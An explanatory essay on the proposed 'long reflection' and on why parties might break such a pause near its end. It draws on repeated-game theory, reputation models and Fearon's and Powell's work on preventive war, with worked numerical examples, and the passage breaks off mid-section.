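# The incentive to defect as the end of a long reflection approaches

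## What a long reflection is and why its end matters

A long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity postpones irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems, while it works out what is worth doing with its future. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill introduced the idea between 2018 and 2020, and most later writing on it responds to one of them. The argument for it starts from past moral errors. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics all his life and still defended slavery. If he could be so wrong, people today probably hold some views that their descendants will find appalling, and a civilization that spread to the stars now would take those views along.

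Ord described the long reflection as the second of three phases in a strategy for humanity on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020, *#72*). Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or some other permanent ruin is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only after that does it set about achieving its potential. Ord puts reflection before action because humanity may be unable to revise a choice about what to do with the universe once it has acted on it.

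There is no agreed length for a long reflection. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, a topic page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, thousands or millions of years from the writer Wei Dai, and perhaps a million from MacAskill. But in an interview that Felix Stocker (2020) quotes in order to criticise it in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, MacAskill pictured 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, which he called "absolutely nothing" beside a future of billions of years. The essay *For A Deep Reflection*, by contrast, argues that once AI can do intellectual work, a few years of AI-assisted reflection might achieve more than people could in 1,000. It adds that Ord never meant his proposal as an exact plan.

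The length of a long reflection affects who has a stake in its ending. Stocker points out that ten thousand years is about 500 generations. Unless lifespans grow enormously, nobody who joins an agreement of that length will live to see it end, and only lasting parties, such as states or institutions, will have a position to protect on the last day. If the reflection takes five years, every signatory can anticipate its end from the start.

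Restraint would cover less of life than the word "pause" suggests. In *The Precipice*, his book of 2020, Ord writes that progress in most areas would carry on, and he offers the Renaissance as a comparison. What has to wait is any step that could by itself fix a large part of the long-term future. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, written in the 2022 summer programme of CHERI, a Swiss initiative for research on existential risk, lists several:

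- launching self-replicating probes, machines that travel to another star and build copies of themselves from the material they find there;
- deliberately signalling to extraterrestrial civilizations;
- deploying a superintelligent AI that nobody could afterwards correct;
- altering human consciousness in ways that people might find impossible to leave behind.

The probes matter most for the question of defection, since they offer one party a large gain at the expense of the rest.

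### What the main texts say about the end

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the reflection could be "as long as it needs to be". He wants it to end in a consensus that people in a thousand years would still accept, rather than wherever today's powers happen to stop fighting. Where values differ too deeply for that, he would take the best compromise available. The book asks for less than a final answer. Humanity needs enough confidence in the broad shape of its aim before each bold step, so the restraint could be lifted gradually. Ord thus describes the state of opinion in which it would be right to stop, but he leaves open who decides that opinion has reached that state, by what vote, and what happens if a powerful party disagrees.

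MacAskill also hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge. In a 2018 podcast interview, he suggested a cruder arrangement in which each of ten billion people receives a ten-billionth of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and may then trade it. He acknowledged that enforcement was an open question. He has since said more about procedure. In a February 2026 conversation with Wiblin, he described "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society can steer itself towards a good future. He compared the task to that of the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process of deliberation and left later outcomes open. He still considers it an open question when the major decisions should be made and through what process.

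The closest proposal to a clause about endings comes from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill is a senior fellow. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space governance and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* proposes requiring members to reauthorize each institution after some period. Its model is Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Talks on definitive agreements opened after five years, and these came into force four years later. The temporary form helped to bring other countries in. This supports writing an ending into an agreement at the outset, though Intelsat's members had far less reason to race one another when the interim terms expired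 than the parties to a long reflection would.

An *exit rule* determines when and how a pause ends. Under a *fixed deadline*, the pause ends on a date set in advance. An *open-ended pause* has no end date and no procedure for ending it. Under a *consensus exit rule*, the pause ends only when all parties, or a large majority, agree. Any of these may need a *fallback*, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree on ending or extending the pause. The fallback affects bargaining long before anyone uses it, because a party that would do well under it has little reason to agree to anything else.

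Ord's and MacAskill's accounts are closest to an open-ended pause with a hope of consensus at the end. The CHERI post adds a time limit, supplemented by a measure of whether people are still changing their minds. Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long Reflection’ Is Crazy Bad Idea*, objects that a society that needs a strong majority to leave the reflection might never leave it.

### Why the moment of resumption could decide so much

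*Resumption* is the moment when the restraint ends and parties may again take the steps they had held back from. It matters because a small lead at that moment could become a permanent share of everything there is to own. Nothing travels faster than light, and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away, so an object that leaves early and fast enough eventually passes beyond the reach of anything sent after it. A party would not need a large fleet if its probes could replicate themselves. If each probe builds two successors at every stop, a single launch leads to about a billion probes after thirty stops. The argument also relies on the conjecture that a party that reaches a star system first and turns its matter to defence might be very hard to dislodge. A party's *position at resumption* is its power relative to the others at that moment, and so the share it can expect.

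The value of a head start depends on how fast each party's probes are. If two parties have equally fast probes and one launches a year earlier in every direction, it arrives a year earlier everywhere, and it takes everything if arrival means possession. But if the early party's probes travel at 90 per cent of the speed of light and the later party's at 91 per cent, the later probes make up a ten-year head start after about 820 light years, in a galaxy some 100,000 light years across. The early launcher then keeps its own neighbourhood and the later one takes most of the rest. A party tempted to go early therefore has to weigh its lead against the better probes its rivals could build by waiting, which makes going early less tempting than it would be if all probes were equally fast. It is less tempting still if attackers have the advantage in interstellar conflict, since early claims would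 then not last.

Permanence could also begin much closer to Earth, even while every probe is still within reach. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports MacAskill's worry that the norms, laws and distribution of power set by the first settlers could determine who may use other celestial bodies at all.

Distance would also make defection harder to punish. When an ordinary treaty lapses, its members are still neighbours and can sanction one another. According to an article in Prospect, human settlements in galaxies far enough apart could no longer make contact. Others could still retaliate against a party's home territory, but not against whatever it had sent far enough away.

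The argument assumes that each party's share depends on its power. MacAskill's equal division would break that link if someone could enforce it against a party strong enough to take more. Ord seems to expect trouble at about this point. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the conversation about humanity's ideal future is calm now but might be "fiercely fought over" once people realise they could act on the answers.

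### Who would break the agreement

*Defection* means breaking the restraint, openly or secretly, before the parties have lifted it. The CHERI post names two sorts of defector. Opportunists would break away before or during the reflection because they hope to gain more resources than they could in direct competition or after the reflection ends. Other parties would defect once they realise the process is not going as they had hoped. The post offers no model or cases in support, but the distinction is useful. An opportunist may not object to where the debate is heading. A disappointed party may be losing the argument while its wealth and military strength hold steady or grow, so loss of influence over the outcome and loss of power are separate warning signs.

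Stocker makes the case for defection more formally. If a party believes it would gain more from reaching the galaxy first than from a completed reflection, breaking the reflection is selfishly rational. He compares this to the Allies' decision to build nuclear weapons, despite the danger, to deny them to the Axis. He adds that the more likely someone is to break the agreement, the less anyone can expect from keeping it, which makes breaking it more attractive and a breach more likely still. He concludes that everybody would put the chance of completion at zero.

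The standard model for the first half of this argument is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two parties each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can bind the other. Here cooperating means holding back and defecting means launching early. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
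| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by holding back. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by holding back. A does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for B. If each does what is best for itself, both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Stocker's spiral belongs to a different game. Let *q* be the chance that B defects. With the payoffs above, A's gain from defecting is 2 if B holds back and 1 if B defects, which averages to 2 − *q*. The gain is always positive, but it shrinks as B becomes more likely to defect. Fear drives defection only where each party would keep the agreement if it could count on the other. Replace the 5 with a 2, so that a lone defector does worse than a party to a successful reflection, and A's gain from defecting becomes 2*q* − 1. A then holds back if it puts the chance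 of B's defection below one half, and defects if it puts it above that. Reassurance and inspection can therefore prevent defection in the second game, but in a single round of the first they change nothing unless a penalty comes with them. Neither game implies that the reflection has zero chance of being completed. That would require at least one party that wants to break away, has the means, and does not expect the others to stop or punish it.

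Stocker sees the deeper difficulty in stopping defection. He thinks that only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone to the agreement, and that creating them would settle in advance some of the questions the reflection was meant to examine. The CHERI post raises a similar worry that a stronger incentive to defect requires harsher enforcement, which makes the enforcer more dangerous.

### Two incentives that are easy to confuse

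A *commitment problem* arises when a party would benefit from binding its own later conduct but cannot, which gives the others good reason to discount its promises. Both players in the table would sign an enforceable contract to hold back. A long pause also creates another form of the problem. A party that is growing stronger might offer today to take no more than half of the available resources at resumption, and everyone might prefer that bargain to a fight. But the others can foresee that it will be strong enough to take more by then.

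The approach of the end creates one incentive to defect, called the *last-period effect*. While a pause has long to run, a party that cheats can expect the others to retaliate, and losing many future rounds of cooperation can outweigh a one-time payoff of 5 instead of 3. Close to a known end, little time remains to punish anyone, so the threat of retaliation loses its force. The effect can tempt even parties that are equally strong, including those whose strength never changes.

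The other incentive to defect comes from a shift in relative power. A *declining party* expects its relative power to fall during the pause, and a *rising party* expects its own to grow. The rising party cannot credibly promise not to use its later strength, so the declining party may prefer to act while it is still strong. This is called the *shifting-power problem*. A declining party may defect even if the threat of retaliation has not weakened, because it expects to lose more by waiting.

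The last-period effect concentrates defection near the end, whereas a declining party may defect as soon as it foresees its decline, perhaps centuries before any deadline. Leaving the end date uncertain weakens the last-period effect but does little to deter a party that knows it will be weaker whenever the end comes. A guaranteed share at resumption would give that party a reason to wait if it believed the guarantee, but every party would still be tempted to take a little more than its share in the final days.

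## Theory: why a known last date can undo cooperation

In theory, the last-period effect can spread back from the final days of a pause to the first. Game theorists show this by *backward induction*, solving a game from its last round to its first.

### Ten rounds, worked backwards

Suppose a pause lasts ten years, and two parties, A and B, play the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section once a year. A party gets 5 for defecting alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both defect and 0 for holding back alone. After each round, each party sees what the other did, and both know that the tenth round is the last.

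In round ten, A does better by defecting whatever B does, as in a single game. A's only reason to hold back would be fear of retaliation in a later round, and there is no later round. B reasons the same way, so both defect. In round nine, A knows that B will defect in round ten whatever happens. Holding back now can't earn B's cooperation later, so A defects in round nine too, as does B. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every earlier round, so both defect from the start. Each party collects 10 over the ten years, whereas each would have collected 30 if both had held back throughout.

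A longer pause does not help, since the same reasoning applies to 10,000 rounds. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) calls the result disturbing, because players in laboratory games commonly cooperate for at least some time and earn more than the theory predicts. Adding more parties and a public record does not help either. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which agents take turns giving up some of their own payoff to help different partners. If everyone knows the number of rounds, self-interested agents never help, even when all of them can see who helped whom.

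The derivation needs strong assumptions. Both parties must know which round is the last, each must know that the other knows it, and so on without limit; game theorists call this *common knowledge*. Each party must also be certain that the other cares only about the payoffs in the table. The last round must have only one *equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which neither party can gain by changing only its own choice. Nothing that matters to either party can happen after that round.

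### When the last round is unknown

Suppose instead that after each round there is a fixed chance *p* of another one, called the *continuation probability*. Suppose also that each party threatens permanent retaliation, meaning that it cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every later round.

If both hold back throughout, each can expect 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *p*). A party that defects now gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*) in total. Holding back is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, and this simplifies to

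*p* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what a defector gains today, and the bottom is the gap between a lone defector's payoff and the payoff under retaliation. At a continuation probability of 0.9, a party expects 30 from cooperating and 14 from defecting. At 0.5, it expects 6 either way. A game with a continuation probability of 0.5 can support cooperation even though it lasts two rounds on average, while a game with a known end cannot, even if it lasts 10,000 rounds.

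Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but far from certain. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every continuation probability, because a party that expects the other to defect does best to defect too. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) surveys experiments and reports that people are more likely to cooperate where an equilibrium can support cooperation.

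The continuation probability also has to stay high. Benoit and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example in which cooperation is impossible even though there is no last round. The continuation probability starts near 1 and gradually falls towards one half. Mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 5. By the formula above, cooperation needs a continuation probability of at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 0) = 0.6. The probability eventually drops below that level permanently, and backward induction from that point rules out cooperation in every earlier round. If a lone defector gets only 4, the requirement is 0.5. The continuation probability never falls below that, so cooperation can last.

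Cooperation could also break down in a pause with no set end date. While the debate about humanity's future is far from settled, the parties may be nearly sure each year that the pause will last another year. As a consensus gets closer, they will be less sure, and the last-period effect can appear.

### What can stop the unravelling

Kreps and colleagues drop the assumption that each party is certain of the other's motives. Suppose B sees a small chance that A is a reciprocator, which plays tit-for-tat, holding back in the first round and afterwards copying whatever B did in the round before. Otherwise A is an ordinary calculating party. An ordinary A now has a reputation to lose. If it defects while B is holding back, it reveals that it is not a reciprocator, and the ten-round argument then applies, so both defect until the end. If it imitates a reciprocator, B cannot tell the difference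 and has reason to go on cooperating. When the end is far off, imitation lets A keep earning 3 instead of 1 for many more rounds. An ordinary A stops imitating near the end, because very few such rounds are left.

Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit, which depends on the chance of facing a reciprocator but not on the length of the game. By their formula, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defection can occur only in the last 3 + 6/*r* rounds of any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both sides, where *r* is the chance that A is a reciprocator. That is 63 rounds if the chance is 10 per cent and 603 if it is 1 per cent. Kreps and colleagues add that the formula is loose. In one of their examples, it allows defection in the last ten rounds, but they would expect it only in the last round.

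If a round is a month, 603 rounds come to about fifty years, so a reflection of several thousand years would be safe for nearly all of its length. A five-year pause has only 60 rounds, so even a 10 per cent chance of facing a reciprocator does not guarantee any cooperation, though it may still occur. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this model in the laboratory and judged it a good predictor.

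Cooperation can survive even if B knows that A is an ordinary party, provided A is unsure whether B knows. A keeps acting like a reciprocator in the hope of deceiving B, and B pretends to be deceived because it profits from A's cooperation.

A long reflection has a more natural source of doubt, since some parties may sincerely prefer completing it to getting ahead alone. Kreps and colleagues also consider this case. If each side sees a small chance that the other has such preferences, cooperation until the last few rounds is an equilibrium. But so is defection throughout, so the parties need some reason to expect the cooperative equilibrium. The doubt must also be mutual. If everyone knows that one of the two would gladly get ahead alone, both defect from the start, no matter how uncertain the other's motives are.

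Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, keep the parties' motives unchanged and study games in which a single round can have more than one equilibrium. If every party does better in one of these equilibria than in another, the parties can use the last rounds to reward or punish earlier behavior. Given enough rounds, they can then sustain almost any feasible average payoff that gives each party at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

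Suppose the ten rounds are followed by an eleventh, in which the parties choose between two settlements. One gives each party 4 and the other gives each party 1, and neither party can gain by departing alone from the settlement that both expect. They agree to adopt the better settlement if both have cooperated in all ten rounds, and the worse one otherwise. A party that defects in round ten gains 2, because it gets 5 instead of 3, but then loses 3 in the settlement, so it cooperates. In round nine it has even more to lose, because defecting would end cooperation in round ten as well as forfeit the better settlement. Reasoning from the last round to the first now supports cooperation. The parties cannot make such a threat in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of its last round.

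Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages is not Commonly Known*, changes only what the players know about the length of the game. He proves that an "exponentially small departure" from common knowledge is enough to make cooperation possible. In his earlier discussion paper, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, the players always know the number of rounds to within one, and almost always know it exactly. Each may also know that the other knows, and know that the other knows this, through many layers, but cooperation becomes possible because the number of layers is finite.

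*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) describes a simpler case that shows why such ignorance helps. Two partners each know privately when they will leave, and the partnership ends when the first one leaves. Suppose A will leave after tomorrow. A expects B to be planning for a longer partnership, and so to cooperate tomorrow if A cooperates today. A therefore cooperates today and shirks only tomorrow, in its last round. Backward induction cannot start, because it requires A to be sure that B will shirk tomorrow whatever A does today.

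Salmi finds that this simple strategy fails if the two leaving dates are too likely to coincide. If a partner loses 1 by cooperating and the other gains 3, the limit is a 50 per cent chance. Above that limit, the partners can still cooperate for most of the game if it is likely to be long and they are not certain that the dates coincide. They then need a more complicated strategy, in which they cooperate at first and start to shirk at random as their own dates approach.

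Neyman's result gives little reason to expect cooperation under a fixed deadline, because a date in a published treaty is about as close to common knowledge as anything in politics. Private uncertainty about the end date is more likely to survive in an open-ended pause, where each government may know roughly when it will lose patience but can only guess when the others will.

### When the parties have to live together afterwards

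The players of the ten-round game have no further dealings after the last round, but the game between parties to a long reflection continues after the pause ends. States that resume settling space in the same year still have to trade and keep the peace, at least near home.

This makes the long reflection more like the games with several equilibria than the plain prisoner's dilemma. Benoit and Krishna (1998) treat every repeated game as a finite run of rounds followed by an "end-game". They prove that cooperation can hold during the finite run if the payoffs of the end-game's equilibria differ enough to support a serious threat. Whether the whole game is finite or infinite matters much less.

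One of their examples resembles a division of space. Two partners play a prisoner's dilemma in which a partner gains 3 by defecting in a round. At the start they pay into a joint account that will hold 8 at the end. Each then announces a division of the money. If the announcements match, each partner takes its share, and otherwise both get nothing. An equal split is an equilibrium, and so is a split that gives one partner all 8, because neither partner can gain by announcing something different. The partners can therefore plan on 4 each if both cooperate and nothing for a partner that defects, so a partner that defected in the last round would gain 3 but lose 4.

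For a long reflection, the better settlement might be MacAskill's equal division of the universe, and the worse one might give a much smaller share to any party that broke the restraint. Access to joint institutions or shared technology could serve the same purpose. With the payoffs in this section, the difference between the settlements must be worth more than 2 to each party to deter a breach that the others are sure to discover. If they have only a one-in-four chance of discovering it, the difference must be worth more than 8.

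The others must also be willing to carry out the threat. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, point out that equilibria of this kind may be vulnerable to renegotiation. If the punishment for a breach hurts everyone, then after a breach everyone has a reason to drop it and negotiate a new agreement. If the parties foresee this, the threat deters nobody. A trade embargo has this weakness because it hurts both sides. Transferring the defector's share to the others is a more credible threat because they would lose by waiving it, but they still need the power to take the share.

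The threat of retaliation can't deter a first mover that nobody can reach. The threshold of 0.5 assumed that retaliation would reduce a defector's payoff to 1 in every later round. Suppose instead that the defector has sent probes beyond its rivals' reach and keeps getting 3 a round whatever they do. The required continuation probability becomes (5 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 1, so the threat would fail in any pause that might end. If the others could hold the defector's payoff down to 2 by seizing what it left at home, the threshold would be two thirds.

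Deterrence therefore depends on how much of what a party values stays within reach of the others, and for how long. A government whose citizens and industry are all on Earth has plenty to lose after a launch, while a movement that cares only about filling distant galaxies with its descendants has very little. Rivals can also threaten the defector's share of space as long as they have faster probes that can overtake the first wave.

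A very large prize weakens deterrence even when the other parties can still punish the defector. If a lone defector's payoff rises from 5 to 100 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 97/99, or about 0.98. The parties would have to expect the pause to last roughly another fifty rounds.

### Secret preparation before the date

In the last years of a pause, a party may do better to prepare in secret than to launch early. If it builds probes in hidden factories, it can send them out on the first lawful day, while its rivals are still gathering materials. It gains this advantage without making the early launch that everyone is watching for. Such preparation is defection only if the agreement forbids it, so the agreement has to define which preparations count.

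The incentive to defect grows as the end date approaches, because the others have less time to discover a hidden programme and respond before the pause ends. Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each year of finding such a programme, and the others then need two years to impose a penalty.

| Years left when preparation starts | Chance of discovery before resumption | Chance of discovery in time for a penalty |
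|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 57% |
| 5 | 41% | 27% |
| 3 | 27% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 0% |

If a head start is worth 1 and a penalty that arrives before the pause ends means a loss of 5, the threat deters preparation only while the chance of discovery in time is above 20 per cent. A party would then not start preparing with five years left, but would with three years left. In the last two years, no penalty could arrive before the pause ended.

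The best time to start forbidden work also depends on how long it takes. A programme that needs twenty years has to begin while other parties still have ample time to detect it, so the rush before the date should consist mainly of work that a party can finish quickly. Detection also becomes harder as resumption approaches, because every party then has good reason to make lawful preparations, such as training crews and testing engines, and a forbidden factory is harder to pick out among many permitted ones.

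Expected cheating near the end can also weaken cooperation in earlier years. If every party assumes that the others will prepare secretly during the last three years, holding back in the year before that no longer leads the others to hold back in return. A party may then start preparing that year to get ahead of the rest. Inspection slows this process because a party that starts earlier is more likely to be caught.

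If penalties still applied after resumption, defection discovered after the deadline could be punished. A large fleet that left on the first day would be strong evidence of earlier work, and the others could respond with a worse settlement for its owner if the fleet or the owner were still within reach. Benoit and Krishna use the same kind of threat in their proof. Near the end of the finite run, there is too little time for ordinary punishments, so the end-game has to deter defection.

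Quicker responses would also help. Benoit and Krishna show that in a game of fixed length, any positive sum to divide at the end is enough to sustain cooperation if the players are patient and can change their moves often enough, because a defector then gains very little before the others react. A pause with monthly inspections and penalties ready in advance could therefore sustain cooperation with a milder threat than one with a conference every five years. But their model assumes that every player sees every move, while a party that prepares in secret tries to hide its moves until resumption.

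## Theory: when a party losing ground prefers to defect early

Political scientists study the declining party's problem under the name *preventive war*, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gave the account that later models build on. Fighting destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so some division of the disputed goods would always leave both better off than a war. Fearon argues that states that understand this still fight preventive wars because the rising state cannot commit to keeping such a division once it is strong enough to demand more.

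### Why the rising party's promise is worth so little

In this model, a rising party and a declining party divide a good worth 1 in every round. The rising party proposes a division, and the declining party either accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war decides the division in all later rounds. The rising party's chance of winning goes up once, between the first and second rounds, and both sides know this in advance.

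Suppose the rising party's chance of winning a war goes up from 0.5 to 0.7. In the first round, it might offer an even split for ever, which both parties would prefer to a war at even odds. But from the second round on, the declining party would accept a share of about 0.3 rather than fight, so the rising party would give up about 0.2 a round by keeping its promise. It could break the promise without losing anything, because the only possible reply is a war that the declining party will probably lose and would rather avoid. The declining party can foresee this in the first round. It therefore treats an offer of one half as an offer of 0.3, and if nothing else makes up the difference, it fights while its chances are still even.

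Both sides agree about who is stronger now and who soon will be, and each understands what the other wants. Fearon stresses that the declining party can have reason to fight now without expecting an attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. The declining party has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting in the second round rather than giving way, the rising party would gain nothing by raising its demands, and there would be no reason to fight in the first round.

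Fearon's main example is July 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which Austrian and German leaders thought might break up Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a preventive attack. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat more aggressive policy, so Russia would have been drawn into pursuing one whatever it had promised. Fearon thinks this logic made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

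An agreement about how to divide space at resumption is the same kind of promise, because it has to be kept when the rising party is strongest.

### When the shift outweighs what peace would save

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) turned this argument into a general condition. Two parties share a flow of benefits worth 1 in each round. Let δ be the weight they put on the next round relative to the present one, so the whole flow is worth *V* = 1/(1 − δ). δ can also stand for the continuation probability, which the previous section called *p*; here *p* will mean a chance of winning. Either party can fight to secure a share of the flow, but fighting destroys part of the total. Let *D*₀ be what the declining party can secure by fighting now, *R*₀ what the rising party can secure now, and *R*₁ what the rising party can secure in the next round.

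To keep the peace, the rising party has to offer its rival at least *D*₀. It can hand over the whole of the present round, which is worth 1. It cannot credibly promise to live on less than *R*₁ from the next round on, because it could always fight and get *R*₁. Its best credible offer is therefore

1 + δ(*V* − *R*₁) = *V* − δ*R*₁.

The declining party fights if *D*₀ is larger than that. Rearranging the terms and subtracting *R*₀ from both sides gives

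δ*R*₁ − *R*₀ > *V* − (*R*₀ + *D*₀).

The left side measures the shift in power towards the rising party. The right side is the surplus the parties save by not fighting, which is everything there is to divide minus what the two could secure by force. Bargaining fails when the shift is larger than the surplus.

For example, let δ be 0.9, so that the flow is worth 10, and let fighting destroy a tenth of it. If the parties are equally likely to win, each can secure 4.5 by fighting now. If the rising party's chance of winning is about to reach 0.7, it will soon be able to secure 6.3. The most it can credibly offer now is 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 6.3), or 4.33. The declining party prefers 4.5, so it fights. The condition for fighting is met because the shift, 1.17, exceeds the surplus, 1. If the rising party's chance were about to reach only 0.65, its best credible offer would be about 4.7, and the declining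 party would not fight.

The condition becomes simpler when both parties are very patient. If fighting destroys a fraction *k* of the total and the rising party's chance of winning is about to increase by *s*, war follows when *s*(1 − *k*) > *k*. If fighting destroys a tenth of the total, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a fifth, the shift has to exceed 25 points, and if it destroys half, no shift is large enough. The risk that a party breaks a pause therefore depends as much on how much a breach would destroy as on how fast the balance of power shifts.

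Powell shows that the same condition covers first-strike advantages. A party that lets a round pass without attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the rival just as the rival's economic growth would. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each gladly live in peace but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game doesn't help them, because whoever is shot can't retaliate later. Launching the first fleet of probes, if nobody could overtake it, would give a similar advantage, even between parties of equal and constant strength.

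A third version arises when the two sides are bargaining over something that is itself a source of power, such as a mountain pass. In a model of Fearon's that Powell examines, the weaker side gives way step by step and never fights as long as each concession shifts power only slightly, even though it knows that each one leads to the next. Bargaining fails when one concession produces a jump in power, and Powell finds that the jump has to be fairly large if war destroys a fixed fraction of what is at stake. This bears on Ord's suggestion that humanity could lift the restraint gradually. Opening a few asteroids to mining at a time would be a series of small steps, but permission to build the first self-replicating factory could be a jump.

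### A pause of a hundred years

In an example with purely illustrative numbers, two parties agree to a pause with a fixed deadline in year 100. Each gains 0.0005 a year while the pause lasts. When it ends, they divide a prize worth 1 in proportion to their power. If either breaks the pause early, they divide the prize at once according to their power in that year, and each loses 0.1 from the breach. One party's power falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.3 over the hundred years.

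If this party keeps the agreement to the end, it collects 0.05 during the pause and 0.3 at resumption, or 0.35 in all. If it defects at once, it gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40. Each year it waits, it gains 0.0005 and loses 0.002 of the prize, so it does best by defecting on the first day.

Suppose instead that the party's power holds at 0.5 until year 80 and then falls to 0.3 by year 90. It can enjoy the pause for 80 years without losing power. If it defects in year 80, it gets 0.04 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.44, more than it would get by defecting at any other time or by waiting for the deadline.

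| Choice | Total payoff, steady decline | Total payoff, late decline |
|---|---|---|
| Defect at once | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Defect in year 40 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Defect in year 80 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Defect in year 90 | 0.265 | 0.245 |
| Keep the pause to year 100 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The deadline is the same in both columns, but the best moment to defect moves by eighty years. Moving the deadline has much less effect. In the case of late decline, a pause of 150 or 200 years leaves year 80 as the best date. Only if the pause lasted more than 280 years would its yearly yield make up for the lost share of the prize. A deadline in year 75 would remove the motive altogether, because the parties would divide the prize before the decline began. (With no date at all, the party would have to guess which would come first.)

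The temptation to defect also passes once the party has lost so much power that it does better to wait for resumption than to accept the losses from a breach. This happens by year 34 in the steady case and by year 85 in the late case. Inspectors guarding against a declining party would therefore need to be most alert just before its decline and early in that decline, whereas the last-period effect calls for alertness near the deadline.

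In the late case, the rising party can see the same forecast. If whoever breaks the pause first also takes an extra 0.01 of the prize from the other, a rising party that expects its rival to defect in year 80 does better to defect in year 79. The declining party, expecting that, prefers year 78, and so on back to the first year. This is the same reasoning as in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, except that it starts from the onset of the decline instead of the last round. The same things can interrupt it, such as doubt about the other side's motives or about the date.

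Under the steady shift, the party gains by defecting even though the shift does not meet Powell's condition in any single year. The party loses only 0.002 of the prize each year, while keeping the pause would save the two of them 0.3 (the prize and the yearly yields come to 1.1, and they could secure only 0.4 each by breaking the pause at once). But the losses add up, and nearly everything of value arrives at the end, so the rising party has little with which to compensate it along the way. Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, analyses shifts that play out over many periods and finds that slow but persistent ones can cause preventive war, which may come only after some delay.

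### What the rising party could offer

In the steady case, the declining party would keep the agreement if waiting were worth an extra 0.05 to it. The rising party has an incentive to provide this, since it gets 0.75 from a completed pause and only 0.40 from a broken one. But its own yield over the hundred years is 0.05, so handing over all of it would only make the declining party indifferent. The rising party would also stop the transfers in year 34, when the declining party no longer had a reason to defect, and the declining party can foresee this.

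If the rising party promised its rival a better share at resumption, it would give up about the same amount, but it could do so more easily because its share of the prize is much larger than its yearly yield. It would need to leave its rival slightly more than 0.35 of the prize instead of 0.30. On the last day it could gain about 0.05 by breaking its promise, so a penalty a little above that would make the promise credible. In the case of late decline, the promised share would have to be at least 0.39 and the penalty about 0.09. If the rising party would lose 0.1 in a fight to take the larger share, it would have reason to keep its promise in both cases.

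The example produces defection because it assumes that a stronger party can take more at resumption without losing anything. That is plausible if taking more just means sending more probes, or faster ones, into systems that nobody occupies yet. It's less plausible if the stronger party has to drive someone out, or if it still depends on trade with the parties it has cheated.

Fearon suggests transferring power itself as another remedy. A rising state may have an incentive to give away or limit some of its new strength because doing so may avert an attack. He sees this incentive behind the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. In the example, the rising party could share launch technology until the balance at resumption stood at 0.64 to 0.36. The other party would then not have to trust it to be generous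 later, but the transfer would have to be early and irreversible. Powell's later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, mentions borrowing and help from third parties as further ways to increase what a rising party can credibly offer.

### A longer future has opposite effects in the two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, a longer future supports cooperation because a defector has more to lose from retaliation. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, points out that a longer future undermines cooperation when power is shifting. He starts from Fearon's model, in which *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising side's chances of winning before and after the shift, *c* is the declining side's cost of war, and δ is the continuation probability.

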